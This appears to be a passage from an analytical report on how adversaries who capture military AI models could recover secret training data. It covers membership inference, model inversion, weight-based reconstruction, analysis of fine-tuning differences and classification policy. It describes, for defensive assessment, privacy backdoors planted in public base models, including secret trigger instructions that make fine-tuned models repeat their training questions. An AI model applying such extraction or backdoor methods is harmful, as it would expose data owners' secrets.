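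A captor who has the weights can also query the model without limit and see every score at full precision. The customer for a sealed export system might see only labels. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) proposes getting around this limit by inferring membership from the power an embedded device draws.

### Does the enemy have the image?

The test requires a candidate image, which an enemy rarely has if the imagery is secret. A satellite operator's sharpest picture of a missile base is stored on the operator's own network and perhaps an ally's. An enemy who had already stolen it would learn little more by finding out that a drone's developer had trained a model on it. The test therefore poses little threat to most classified training images. Reconstruction is a greater worry because it doesn't need a candidate image.

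The objection fails when the enemy wants to know who else has a picture. The launcher photograph is one case. In another, a state shares imagery with a partner on condition that the partner not pass it on, and later tests a weapon the partner has sold abroad. In both cases the test is meant to detect a leak or a broken promise. The state would need other evidence before accusing anyone, because individual hits can be unstable. The ministry also could not easily trace the leak by giving each official a slightly different copy, because a model trained on one copy would probably be more confident about all of them.

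Commercial satellite images are another exception, because the enemy can buy the same ones. The developer's choice of images may still be secret, since it could show which bases the developer studied and when. The size of the archive makes that choice hard to recover. Suppose the archive holds a million frames and the developer used 1,000. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would give 100 true hits and 999 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10. The same rates here would give 22 true hits and about 10 false ones. An enemy could improve on this by testing only frames of its own bases, but it would also have to guess how the developer cut the frames into smaller tiles. A small drone's detector was more likely trained on pictures taken from drones, so the risk applies mainly to exported reconnaissance systems.

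The specific image matters least when the enemy wants to know whether the developer had any pictures of a particular object or place. Researchers have studied this question mostly for people. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) studies attacks on networks that recognise the same person in different images, where the attacker has other pictures of the person but perhaps none of the training pictures. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) treats the problem as a form of property inference, in which the attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs alone whether it was trained on a subject's data. *Range Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) extends the question to whether any training record falls within a chosen range, such as all the pictures of one person.

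An army can take as many pictures as it likes of its own prototype or air base. It could train comparison models with and without some of them, then run the rest through the captured model. Many weak signals may add up. If ten pictures each favoured membership by 1.5 to 1 and were independent, together they would favour it by about 58 to 1. Pictures of the same place are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, and the army would have to measure it on the comparison models.

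Such a test should work better for a place than for a vehicle, because an air base has its own pattern of runways and shelters, while tanks of the same type look much alike. A hit on a mass-produced tank would probably show only that the developer had pictures of that type, which the target library already reveals. If only one copy of a prototype exists, though, any picture of the type is a picture of that vehicle. The prototype's owner would then learn from a convincing hit that the enemy has seen it, without needing the enemy's photograph.

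## Can secret training images be reconstructed from the weights?

Researchers have recovered recognisable copies of training images from a network's weights, but mostly from small classifiers trained on a few hundred images. Nobody appears to have done it with a full-size object detector. Producing a picture typical of a class is much easier, and the result can look realistic enough to be mistaken for a copy of a training image.

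A captor who mistakes an image typical of a class for an actual training photograph could draw badly wrong conclusions. An image typical of the class "missile launcher" may blend features of a hundred launchers, and its shadows, background and sharpness need not match any photograph the developer held.

### Model inversion

In training, the computer keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Model inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. The attacker usually starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score for the chosen class, moves all the pixels a short step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The search looks for the image x that maximises

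log p(c | x; θ) + k · r(x)

Here p is the network's confidence that x belongs to class c, r (the prior) measures how realistic x looks, and k sets how much realism counts. Without a prior, the search usually produces noise, because networks assign high confidence to many patterns that people can't recognize.

Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated the inversion attack in 2015, and the "Philip" example from Sandia follows the same idea. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a study of several attacks on models, notes that the main version needs the weights and that a black-box version performs less well. Faces suit the method because each class contains one person. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues got noisy, blurred pictures when they tried inversion on a network that separated animals from vehicles, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). The images recovered in *Mining Data Impressions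 from Deep Models* (2021) were good enough to train other networks but looked little like the originals.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced a much stronger prior, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns from a collection of images to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic new image. The attacker searches over those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like a plausible photograph.

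The generator also adds details that were never in the captured model. Suppose a captor trains a generator on public photographs of tanks and uses it to invert the captured network's class for a new type. The network responds to a low turret and a long barrel, so the search produces a picture with both. The picture also has six road wheels and muddy side skirts, because the generator learned to draw tanks that way. If the network's score hardly depends on the number of wheels, the six wheels are evidence only about the public photographs. The captor could check by editing the picture to show five wheels and seeing whether the score falls.

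Attacking several models at once can improve the reconstructed images, according to *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion* (2021). An army that has captured successive versions of one munition could try this on the models in them.

### A test pipeline for military models

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), from Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy, describe a test for developers whose models an enemy might capture in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*. Their software inverts each class of a model many times to generate images, then captions and labels them using vision-language models, which connect images with text. It averages four scores, and rates the risk as low if the average is below 55% and high if it is above 65%.

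They first tested it on STL-10, a public collection of everyday images in ten classes, using an inversion method with a ready-made generator. Of three standard architectures, they rated VGG16 high risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. The scores hardly changed when they made 100 pictures per class instead of 10 or switched between two captioning models, although one captioning model put ResNet50 just inside the medium-risk range. They also tried Zhang's method on VGG16. The longest run took 48 hours and averaged 60.7%, which was lower than the result with the ready-made generator, although it did better on two of the four scores.

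They then trained a VGG16 network on public photographs of military vehicles in five broad classes: air defence, tanks, self-propelled artillery, and the BMP and BTR families of troop carriers. The network classified 69.8% of new photographs correctly. They made 50 pictures per class, first with the ready-made generator and then with one trained on the network's training photographs. For the second run, they also tuned the vision-language models on military vehicles.

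| Score | What it measures | Ready-made tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | How often a separate classifier puts the pictures in the right class | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | How often the captions lead to the right class | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | How often a vision-language model picks the right class name | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model-stealing loss | Accuracy of the separate classifier on the target's training data, after further training on the pictures | 23.3% | 26.3% |
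| Average | | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both averages count as low risk. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low scores to the target's modest accuracy and to classes that resemble each other more than those in STL-10. But both averages are raised by the near-perfect quality loss, which is high because the inversion saves only pictures that the target already classifies correctly. The group concedes that this score is a poor guide to what the pictures look like. The other three scores average 21% and 29%, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. The pictures were also useless for copying the model. The separate classifier's accuracy on test photographs fell from 69.8% to 24.9% after it trained on the reconstructed pictures.

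However, a low score does not prove that the pictures were poor. The untuned labelling model identified only 11% of real photographs of military vehicles, so it might well have failed to recognise a perfect picture of a tank. Tuning raised that share to 36%.

The second run can't establish the group's conclusion that better tools caused the target to leak more. Its generator had learned directly from the secret photographs, so it could draw the vehicles without using the target. Tuning the vision-language models could also have raised two of the scores on its own. Running the same tools against a network trained on different photographs would show how much of the increase came from the target.

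None of the four scores compares a picture with the training photographs. The pipeline therefore measures inversion, and even a score of 100% would not show that it had recovered a copy of a training record from the model.

### Solving for the training images

Haim and colleagues looked for actual training images. They used the weighted sum over training images that also underlies the membership attack by Golbari and colleagues. For a network with two classes, it is

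θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ is its gradient, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the coefficients λᵢ are zero or positive. The membership attack solves only for the coefficients, but Haim's group treated the images as unknown too. They started with random images and coefficients and adjusted both until the sum came close to the real weights.

Reconstruction can work because each weight supplies one equation. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so 500 images and their coefficients make about 1.5 million unknowns. The network had about 4.1 million weights, so there were more equations than unknowns.

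The network was simple, with three fully connected layers, and was trained on 500 photographs labelled as animals or vehicles. The attack recovered dozens of them, slightly noisy but easy to match with the originals. The group used SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, and counted anything above 0.4 as a good match. Only photographs near the boundary between the two classes were recovered, since λᵢ is zero for the rest.

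The training conditions made the attack easier. The network trained for a million passes through the data, starting from unusually small weights in the first layer, and still classified only 77.6% of new photographs correctly. Recovery was harder with more training images, and the group had difficulty with convolutional networks, the type most detectors use. They also picked the best results from 100,000 candidates by comparing them with the real training set, which a captor does not have.

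### How far later work has scaled

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes, but the images were still at most 32 by 32 pixels. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, reconstructed images of 224 by 224 pixels by attacking a small classifier that took its input from a large public network. The public network, which they left unchanged, reduced each photograph to 768 numbers. The attack recovered those numbers and then searched for a picture that would produce them.

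Most of these classifiers had trained on 100 photographs of food or wildlife, and in the two-class tests nearly all were more than 95% accurate on new ones. The attack can therefore work on accurate models. In tests with up to 2,000 photographs, it recovered a smaller share as the training set grew. Its second step is a kind of inversion, so it too can invent detail. With one public network, the group used an image generator for this step, and some of the results matched the original only in the type of object.

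Oz and colleagues also found a way to choose good candidates without seeing the training set. Turning one candidate from a set of numbers into a picture took 30 minutes on a data-centre processor, so 25,000 candidates would have taken 17 months. Good candidates tended to resemble one another, so the group sorted the candidates into clusters and made one picture for each of the 45 largest, which takes less than a day.

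Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, argue that an attacker could recover an entire training set when the number of weights, p, is well above n × d, the number of images times the number of values in each. They proved parts of this for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, n × d is about 307,000, and the reconstruction error fell only when p reached roughly that size. With ten times as many weights, all 100 reconstructed images were recognisable. They report that their method also works on deep residual networks, which are closer to practical image recognisers.

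A detector the size of YOLOv8m, with 25.9 million weights, would be far below this threshold. A 640 × 512 thermal image has 327,680 values, so

25.9 million / 327,680 ≈ 79 images

and the detector would probably have trained on thousands. The calculation is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels are similar and an image holds less information than its pixel count suggests. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proved for a similar simplified network that the requirement falls if the images vary in only a limited number of independent ways. A rule about recovering the whole set also leaves open whether a few unusual images could survive in a detector's weights.

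Tansley's method uses the change in the weights during training, so the attacker needs both the starting and final weights. According to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025), Loo and colleagues' earlier extension of Haim's attack also requires both. A captor has only the final weights, unless the developer started from a public model.

An attacker who solves Haim's equations perfectly may still recover the wrong images. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many sets of images can satisfy the equations equally well. For example, an attacker can sometimes replace two training images with a blend of both and still match the weights exactly. In one experiment, runs of the attack from different starting points fitted the equations almost equally well, but some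 ended much further from the true data than others. When the group shifted the pixel values of CIFAR images before training, the attack produced what looked like averages of several photographs.

Haim's attack succeeded on ordinary images with no prior knowledge beyond the range of possible pixel values. Refael and colleagues suggest keeping that range secret by adding a hidden shift to the training images. A weapon's software would have to apply the same shift to its camera's images, so a captor might find the shift among the preprocessing settings, unless the developer had folded it into the model's first layer.

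The groups also disagree about whether longer training makes the attack less reliable. Refael's theory implies that it does, but Haim and Oz both got better reconstructions from networks that had trained for longer. Their attackers had more prior knowledge than the theory allows, which may explain the difference.

### An adversary who knows every record but one

If a model were the average of five numbers, anyone who knew the average and four of the numbers could work out the fifth. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) showed that, by the same reasoning, an attacker who knows all but one of the training records can recover the missing one exactly from a logistic regression or similar model, whether or not the model overfits.

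Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle's group trained thousands of them, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing image. The group then trained another network to infer the stand-in from the weights, and applied it to the target model's weights. For CIFAR-10, they repeated the test on 1,000 missing images and compared the average error with the error from guessing the most similar image the attacker already had.

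| CIFAR-10 test | Average squared pixel error |
|---|---|
| Most similar image already known | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's scores | 0.0198 |
| Target uses ReLU neurons, a very common type | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the starting weights | 0.0931 |

The attack failed in the last two cases, where choosing the most similar known image would have worked better. The target networks were also small, with 55,000 parameters, and classified only about 40% of new images correctly. The attacker needed about 10,000 comparison networks to do better than choosing the most similar known image.

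*SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of reconstruction attacks, argues that this scenario differs greatly from common ones. Balle and colleagues themselves call their adversary unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that stops such a strong attacker will also stop weaker ones. The nearest military case might be a developer who adds one classified picture to a public dataset. If the developer adds fifty, the enemy is missing fifty records, and this attack recovers only one.

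### The sceptical case

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Josep Domingo-Ferrer argues that researchers have overstated all these risks, and that defences such as differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten or more percentage points, may often be unnecessary. Domingo-Ferrer says membership inference usually leaves a person able to deny having been in the data, because someone else may share the same age, job and postcode. The paper also cites a review that found no membership attack that is both reliable and affordable against an accurate model that does not overfit.

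Domingo-Ferrer argues that training data is hard to reconstruct, for three main reasons. Testing every possible record for membership in the training set is impractical, because a record with 64 bits of information is already as hard to guess as an encryption key, and an image has far more. Methods that recover images directly need the gradients from training, which outsiders see only when several parties train a model together. And an attacker who obtains a convincing picture cannot tell whether it was in the training set.

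The attacks described here improve an image step by step or calculate it from the weights, so the argument about guessing is correct but does not apply to them. The claim about gradients does not account for Haim's and Balle's attacks, which use the finished model. Their results come from small networks, though, and for a detector trained on tens of thousands of images, the evidence so far supports Domingo-Ferrer's view that recovering copies is unlikely. The evidence is less reassuring for a small classifier trained on a few dozen pictures of a rare radar.

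The most serious objection is that a reconstructed picture is hard to verify, and Refael's proof reinforces it. But an enemy state can sometimes check a picture against its own records. If a reconstruction shows one of its air bases with a half-built hangar, the state knows when the hangar looked like that. A stranger looking at a reconstructed hospital record usually has nothing comparable to check it against. The check works only if the state didn't train its own generator on pictures of the base, because the generator might then have reproduced the hangar from those pictures.

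Deniability also matters less outside a courtroom, because a ministry looking for the source of a leaked photograph can act on evidence too weak for a conviction.

### What a blurred picture can disclose

Most classes in a target library are the enemy's own vehicles, and an army learns little from a blurred reconstruction of its own tank. At most, it may be able to infer the angle from which the developer usually saw the tank. It would learn even less from a picture of a common truck.

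The loss could be greater if the developer included images of the owner's secret equipment in the training data so that the weapon would not attack it. A blurred reconstruction of an unannounced aircraft could reveal the shape of its wings or the position of its engines.

A strong prior could mislead the captor, since a generator trained on known aircraft will tend to draw a known aircraft. The captor might learn more from a simple preference for smooth images, even though the result would be blurrier. The captor could also repeat the inversion with several generators, each trained on different aircraft, and trust only the features that appear every time.

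In the earlier infrared detector example, output 12 responded to none of the army's 40 vehicle types. If every inversion of that output showed a long box with a row of evenly spaced warm windows, the army would have reason to suspect that the output represented a bus rather than its new rocket launcher.

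## What leaks when a military model is adapted from a public one?

Most developers who need a large model take a base model, which someone else has trained for general use, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In November 2024 Scale AI, an American data company, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's public Llama 3 language model fine-tuned on material that included military doctrine and humanitarian law. The same month Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military question-answering model, ChatBIT, from an earlier Llama model and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. A drone's detector is more likely to start from a public image model, such as one of the trained YOLO models that Ultralytics publishes.

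Starting from a public model saves data and computing, but it also lets the enemy download the model as it was before the military trained it on anything secret.

### The weight difference

A captor who has the recovered weights and the public ones can subtract one set from the other:

Δ = θ_final − θ_base

By the training rule described earlier, Δ is the sum of all the fine-tuning steps, each computed from the fine-tuning data. When a developer trains from scratch, the captor does not know the random starting weights, and not knowing them was enough to defeat Balle's reconstruction of a missing training image. A captor who has the public base model knows the starting weights of every layer except those the developer added, usually the last one, which holds the new classes.

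The weapon's software may obscure the difference between the public and military models' weights. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the developer stores them as 8-bit integers, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.001 usually disappears in the rounding. A few weights near a rounding boundary will still round to the next value, leaving a faint trace of the change.

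The public base model also gives the captor a comparison for membership tests. The likelihood-ratio test requires knowing how confident a model would be about a record it had never trained on, and a public base has presumably never trained on a secret one. If a captured language model predicts the wording of one classified report far better than its base does, but predicts similar reports only slightly better, the first report was probably in the fine-tuning data. The comparison is less direct for a detector, because the base has no output for a class that the developer added, such as a launcher. The captor would have to fine-tune copies of the base on its own pictures, but this takes much less computing than training comparison models from scratch.

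Starting from a public model can reduce how much training data leaks. In tests by Jebreel and colleagues, networks that started from a pretrained one leaked fewer of their training images than networks trained from scratch. A network that already recognises wheels and edges has less to memorise. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class.

A military dataset may be smaller still. A developer with 200 pictures of a rare radar may show the network each one a hundred times, which encourages memorising. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tracked a language model with 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning on emails from Enron, an energy company. Four extraction methods recovered almost nothing before fine-tuning, but after five passes through the data, 18% to 35% of their output was genuine.

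### How much can a small adapter hold?

Developers often leave the base unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If W is one of the base's weight matrices, with d_out rows and d_in columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (a/r) · B · A

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scale. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r · (d_in + d_out) weights. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, that is

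16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights

compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix, or 0.78%. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter for this layer takes up 262 kB.

A file that small can still hold a good deal of specific information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. General knowledge doesn't help predict a random sequence, so any success had to come from what the adapter had stored. On a small language model, the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight. At that rate, 131,072 weights hold 33 to 56 kB. A position on the earth's surface, accurate to about a metre, takes 50 bits, so even 33 kB could hold about 5,000 positions. A real adapter usually modifies dozens of matrices, so it could hold more.

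This is an upper limit, which the adapters approached only after very long training on data with no patterns to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much of the capacity for the task itself. Even so, when Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data of a more normal task, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. The same adapter stored none of the secrets when trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, because it hardly ever produced a secret by chance. A developer could use reinforcement learning to improve a model's behaviour without exposing planted facts, but not to teach it those facts.

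### Finding out what the data was about

Most of the research on reading a fine-tuned model concerns language models, and much of it tries to identify the subject of the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base models and their fine-tuned versions on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the two models' internal values, or activations, over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "Culinary", although the test text had nothing to do with cooking. When they amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training documents.

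The group gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent could also put five questions to the base and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models and came close to the specific details for 30%. An agent that could only ask questions identified the broad subject for 39% and came close to the details for 1%, even with 50 questions.

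These models were trained on unusually uniform data, and Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker. When the two kinds were mixed equally, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject without details, but some models also learned the intended facts less well. Using fewer training documents weakened the traces too, so a small dataset may leave weaker traces if the developer doesn't compensate by repeating it.

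Mixing in other data offers less protection against a later method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the base and fine-tuned models gave to every possible next token in ordinary web text, and listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. The list indicated the subject of the fine-tuning more reliably than Minder's method did, even when the training data contained two unrelated documents for every relevant one. In another test, developers had given a model 52 false beliefs about other AI systems and then trained it to hide them. The list still contained words related to about a third of the beliefs. The method needs the scores but not the weights, so an export customer whose system displays its scores could try it with a downloaded copy of the base model.

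*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared what an attacker can learn from different kinds of access. The test used 36 adapters for one small language model. The adapters were trained on 18 datasets in five subjects, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier had to name the subject of adapters whose dataset it had never seen.

| What the classifier used | Correct subject |
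|---|---|
| Text the model wrote | 64% |
| Activations | 61% |
| Summary statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |
| Guessing | 20% |

With so few datasets, the result for the weights could be chance. The statistics also measured only the size of the changes, not their direction, so a better analysis of the weights might work as well as running the model. However, when the classifier had already seen another adapter trained on the same dataset, it identified the dataset from the weights every time, even if the two adapters had trained on mostly different samples. An army that captured two types of munition might therefore be able to tell that their developers had drawn on the same dataset, provided that both developers had used the same base model and a similar training procedure.

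### Recovering the data itself

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used the weight difference Δ to search for text that could replace the secret data. They calculated which way training on each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages would push the weights of the base, a GPT-2 language model. They then picked 1,000 passages whose combined push was closest in direction to Δ and trained a new copy of the base on them, using labels from the fine-tuned model.

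| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting articles into 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews as good or bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages provided much of the training benefit of the real data, but they were not copies of it. On a measure of the distance between two sets of text, the passages selected for the news task scored 1.07 and random ones scored 1.11, while the real records would have scored about 0.69. A captor could use the method to build a substitute training set, which would help in copying a capability but would not reveal any secret documents.

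Morris and colleagues got better results when they put some of the real training records in the pool, and they suggest that an adversary might be able to locate such records. The experiments covered only text, but if the same held for images, an enemy who had bought the satellite archive a developer used could search it for the images the developer chose.

Getting a language model to repeat its training text is a more direct threat. Attackers have mostly done this by supplying the opening words of a record, which an enemy seldom knows. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that naming a topic worked better than supplying likely opening words for nearly all the models and datasets tested, whether or not anyone had tampered with the training data. An enemy can easily supply topics, such as the names of its own bases. The danger is greatest for a planning or intelligence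 assistant on a captured computer, because it produces text, while a drone's detector produces only boxes around objects.

### How much of this applies to image models?

The evidence on fine-tuned image models is thinner. *W2T* (2026) describes a program that predicts attributes of an adapter's training data by reading the adapter's weights, without running the model. It worked to some extent on adapters trained on selected faces and bird species, and so did several simpler methods. A military version might predict whether an adapter's training pictures showed wheeled or tracked launchers. As in other property-inference attacks, the captor would first need many adapters with known training data to train the program.

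Minder and colleagues also examined three public models that take pictures and text, which their developers had adapted to medical images, food and remote sensing. The traces were almost absent, probably because the training data was more varied. The agent still sometimes worked out the purpose, although it could not send the models pictures. Testing by hand, the researchers found that when they asked an adapted model to describe an image without attaching one, it often described the kind of image it had trained on. The unadapted model usually refused because there was no image.

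Oz and colleagues reconstructed whole training images only when the public network stayed frozen, and they did not test models in which fine-tuning had changed the entire network. Their results also depended heavily on the choice of public network, because some networks discard more of the image than others. A developer who plans to train only a final classifier could therefore reduce the exposure by choosing a public network that is hard to invert. None of these experiments used an object detector.

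### Tampered base models

The enemy may also have supplied the public base model, and may have altered it to store examples from the military's fine-tuning data. When a training example activates a neuron, the neuron's weights shift in proportion to its inputs. If only one example ever activated the neuron, the shift would be a scaled copy of that example, but in ordinary training the shifts from thousands of examples blur together. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that someone who tampers with a base model before publishing it can prevent this blurring. Certain neurons in their models each captured one example during the victim's fine-tuning and then switched off, so that later training could not overwrite it. Anyone who knew of the tampering and obtained the finished weights could read out the stored examples.

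Feng and Tramèr demonstrated this on both vision and language models. They recovered recognisable greyscale versions of the training pictures from an image model fine-tuned on photographs of everyday objects, and nearly perfect sentences from a text model. The tampered models stored dozens of training examples. The tampering reduced the models' accuracy and sometimes ruined the fine-tuning altogether, which a developer would notice. Feng and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would retrain the entire model, and left adapters for later work.

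This attack requires access to the fine-tuned model's weights, so it is a remote worry for most companies, whose customers can only query the model. But a hostile state that published a popular free model could get the weights of a military model built on it by capturing the weapon. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who tampers with the base model can also learn with certainty, from queries alone, whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. They also found that when a model is trained with differential privacy, tampering brings the leak close to the maximum the privacy guarantee allows. Developers who accept a loose privacy limit because they expect real attacks to fall well short of it are therefore unsafe if they start from an untrusted base model.

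A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used tampering to make membership inference more effective against both image and language models. It recommends that the publishers of base models release checksums, short codes calculated from a file, which change if anyone alters the file. A developer can use a checksum to detect changes made to a model after its release, but not tampering by the original publisher.

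Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, made the attack much more productive for language models. They trained a base model to repeat the questions in its training data when given a secret instruction. After someone else fine-tuned the model on new data, the same instruction made it repeat the new questions. The attacker only needed to query the model, and in the best realistic case recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word. Training for longer did not remove the behaviour, and differential privacy did so only by making the model substantially less useful. The attack depends on fine-tuning the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Turning this off should remove most of the danger, though the answers might still leak in other ways.

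### Hiding the base or the adapter

The name Defense Llama reveals its base model, but a munition's maker can keep secret which public model it used. A captor who has the weights will probably still be able to identify it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the captor can compare the recovered model with every public model of the same architecture and look for a close match. Any layers the developer left frozen will match almost exactly. Rane cites work by Horwitz and colleagues that reconstructed the family tree of a group of fine-tuned models from their weights alone. A publisher can also make its model's descendants recognisable by planting a marker that survives fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did.

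The captor may not need the exact base. In five cases, Minder and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with an earlier version of its base, from before the publisher had trained it to hold conversations. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as it did with the exact base. This suggests that an extra round of unclassified training may not hide the secret data, at least if the secret data comes last and is narrow. Even without a base to compare, a captor might find which weights changed. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks that examine a language model's weights and identify the ones that fine-tuning updated.

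A developer who used an adapter can merge it into the base by calculating W′ in advance and discarding A and B. The weapon then carries a single set of weights, with no separate file to show which part came from the military data. But a captor who has identified the base can subtract W from W′ to recover the product of B and A, apart from rounding errors. The difference also shows the adapter's rank, because at rank 16 every row is a combination of the same 16 patterns. If the base is unknown, the captor may be able to recover it from several captured versions. Rane reports that Horwitz and colleagues have reconstructed a model's original weights from several copies fine-tuned with adapters.

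Merging several adapters makes it harder to tell which dataset caused which change, but it does not necessarily hide what the datasets were about. Kocher and colleagues separated the two main topics of a model trained on both cake baking and computer code. If a developer has an adapter for each region or mission, keeping them separate can be better, because a drone then needs only the adapter for its own flight and its loss does not expose the others.

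### Keeping sensitive facts in a database

The developer can also leave sensitive documents out of training and keep them in the database of a retrieval system. When a user asks a question, a program searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from a secret report that never influenced its weights, so attacks on the weights cannot recover the report.

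The weakness of retrieval is that the database holds the reports in full. If it is on the captured computer and unencrypted, the enemy can read them, which is far worse than having to infer them from the weights. Even if the files are encrypted, anyone who can still operate the system can ask it questions and may get long quotations from the reports. The database can instead stay on a server at headquarters, but then the system stops working properly when jamming cuts the link. Retrieval also doesn't protect secrets that the model learned from other data, such as the style of the reports it trained on or the subjects its developer cared about.

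Retrieval gives the owner more control than fine-tuning. The owner can load only the documents for one mission, delete a report without retraining, and choose which records to include for each customer. With fine-tuning, the owner has to make these choices before training, because nobody can reliably remove a single report from the weights.

A detector can use a general public network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, then compare that list with stored ones for known targets. Adding a new launcher requires only a few new lists and no training. However, an enemy who captures the weapon may be able to turn the stored lists back into pictures. Oz and colleagues did this with lists of the same kind, which they first had to recover from a classifier's weights. A captor who found the lists stored on the weapon could skip that step.

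## Who decides whether a model trained on classified data may be fielded or exported?

In the United States, several officials share the decision. An original classification authority, a senior official authorised in writing to classify information, decides which information about a weapon is secret. An authorising official approves its software for use. If the weapon is for export, foreign disclosure officers decide what classified information the customer may receive, and the State Department usually has to approve the sale. All of them need to know whether model weights trained on secret images are themselves secret, but none of the main public rules specifies this.

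Officials could classify a model's weights at the level of the most sensitive image used in training, or according to what someone could recover from the weights. Under the second approach, a detector trained on Secret images could be unclassified if nobody could extract anything secret from it.

How a model's weights are classified matters less if the model stays in a guarded building than if a munition carries it towards the enemy. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had been allowed to read such data but not learn from it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data centre and the Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data. Weights that stay there can take the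 classification of their training data with little practical difficulty. The main worry is then that a model shared across the department might reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance.

### The case for inheritance

President Obama's 2009 executive order, *Classified National Security Information*, sets the basic US rules. It defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and anyone who does this must carry the original markings over to the new material. On a broad reading, training a model fits this definition, because every step changes the weights by an amount calculated from the training images.

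The American contractor Everforth ECS says that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". *Can we trust machine learned models to keep our secrets?* (2020), from the British defence company Roke, more cautiously suggests treating a model like its training data unless the owner can be certain that the information in it will stay confidential. Nobody can be certain of that for a large neural network, so Roke's advice is close to Everforth ECS's position in practice. Roke cites no UK government rule on the point. It accepts that owners sometimes have to share a model with people they don't trust, and for those cases it recommends balanced training data and differential privacy.

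Inheritance protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. US officials can classify most information for up to 25 years, so a satellite image from 2026 may have to stay secret until 2051. Suppose the chance that someone finds a way to recover it from the weights is 3% a year. Over two years the risk is about 6%, but over 25 years it is

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 53%.

The 3% figure is invented, but the attacks are improving. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers learned to reconstruct much larger training images, though still only from small classifiers.

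A release is also hard to undo. A post on a Canisius University blog describes a hypothetical Secret-level language model that turns out to produce Top Secret material. The model would become Top Secret, and its owners would immediately have to take it offline and clear the machines. An army can do that with its own servers, but not with munitions that the enemy has already collected. Similarly, under Obama's order, an agency may reclassify information it has declassified and released to the public only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably get the information back without drawing undue attention to it.

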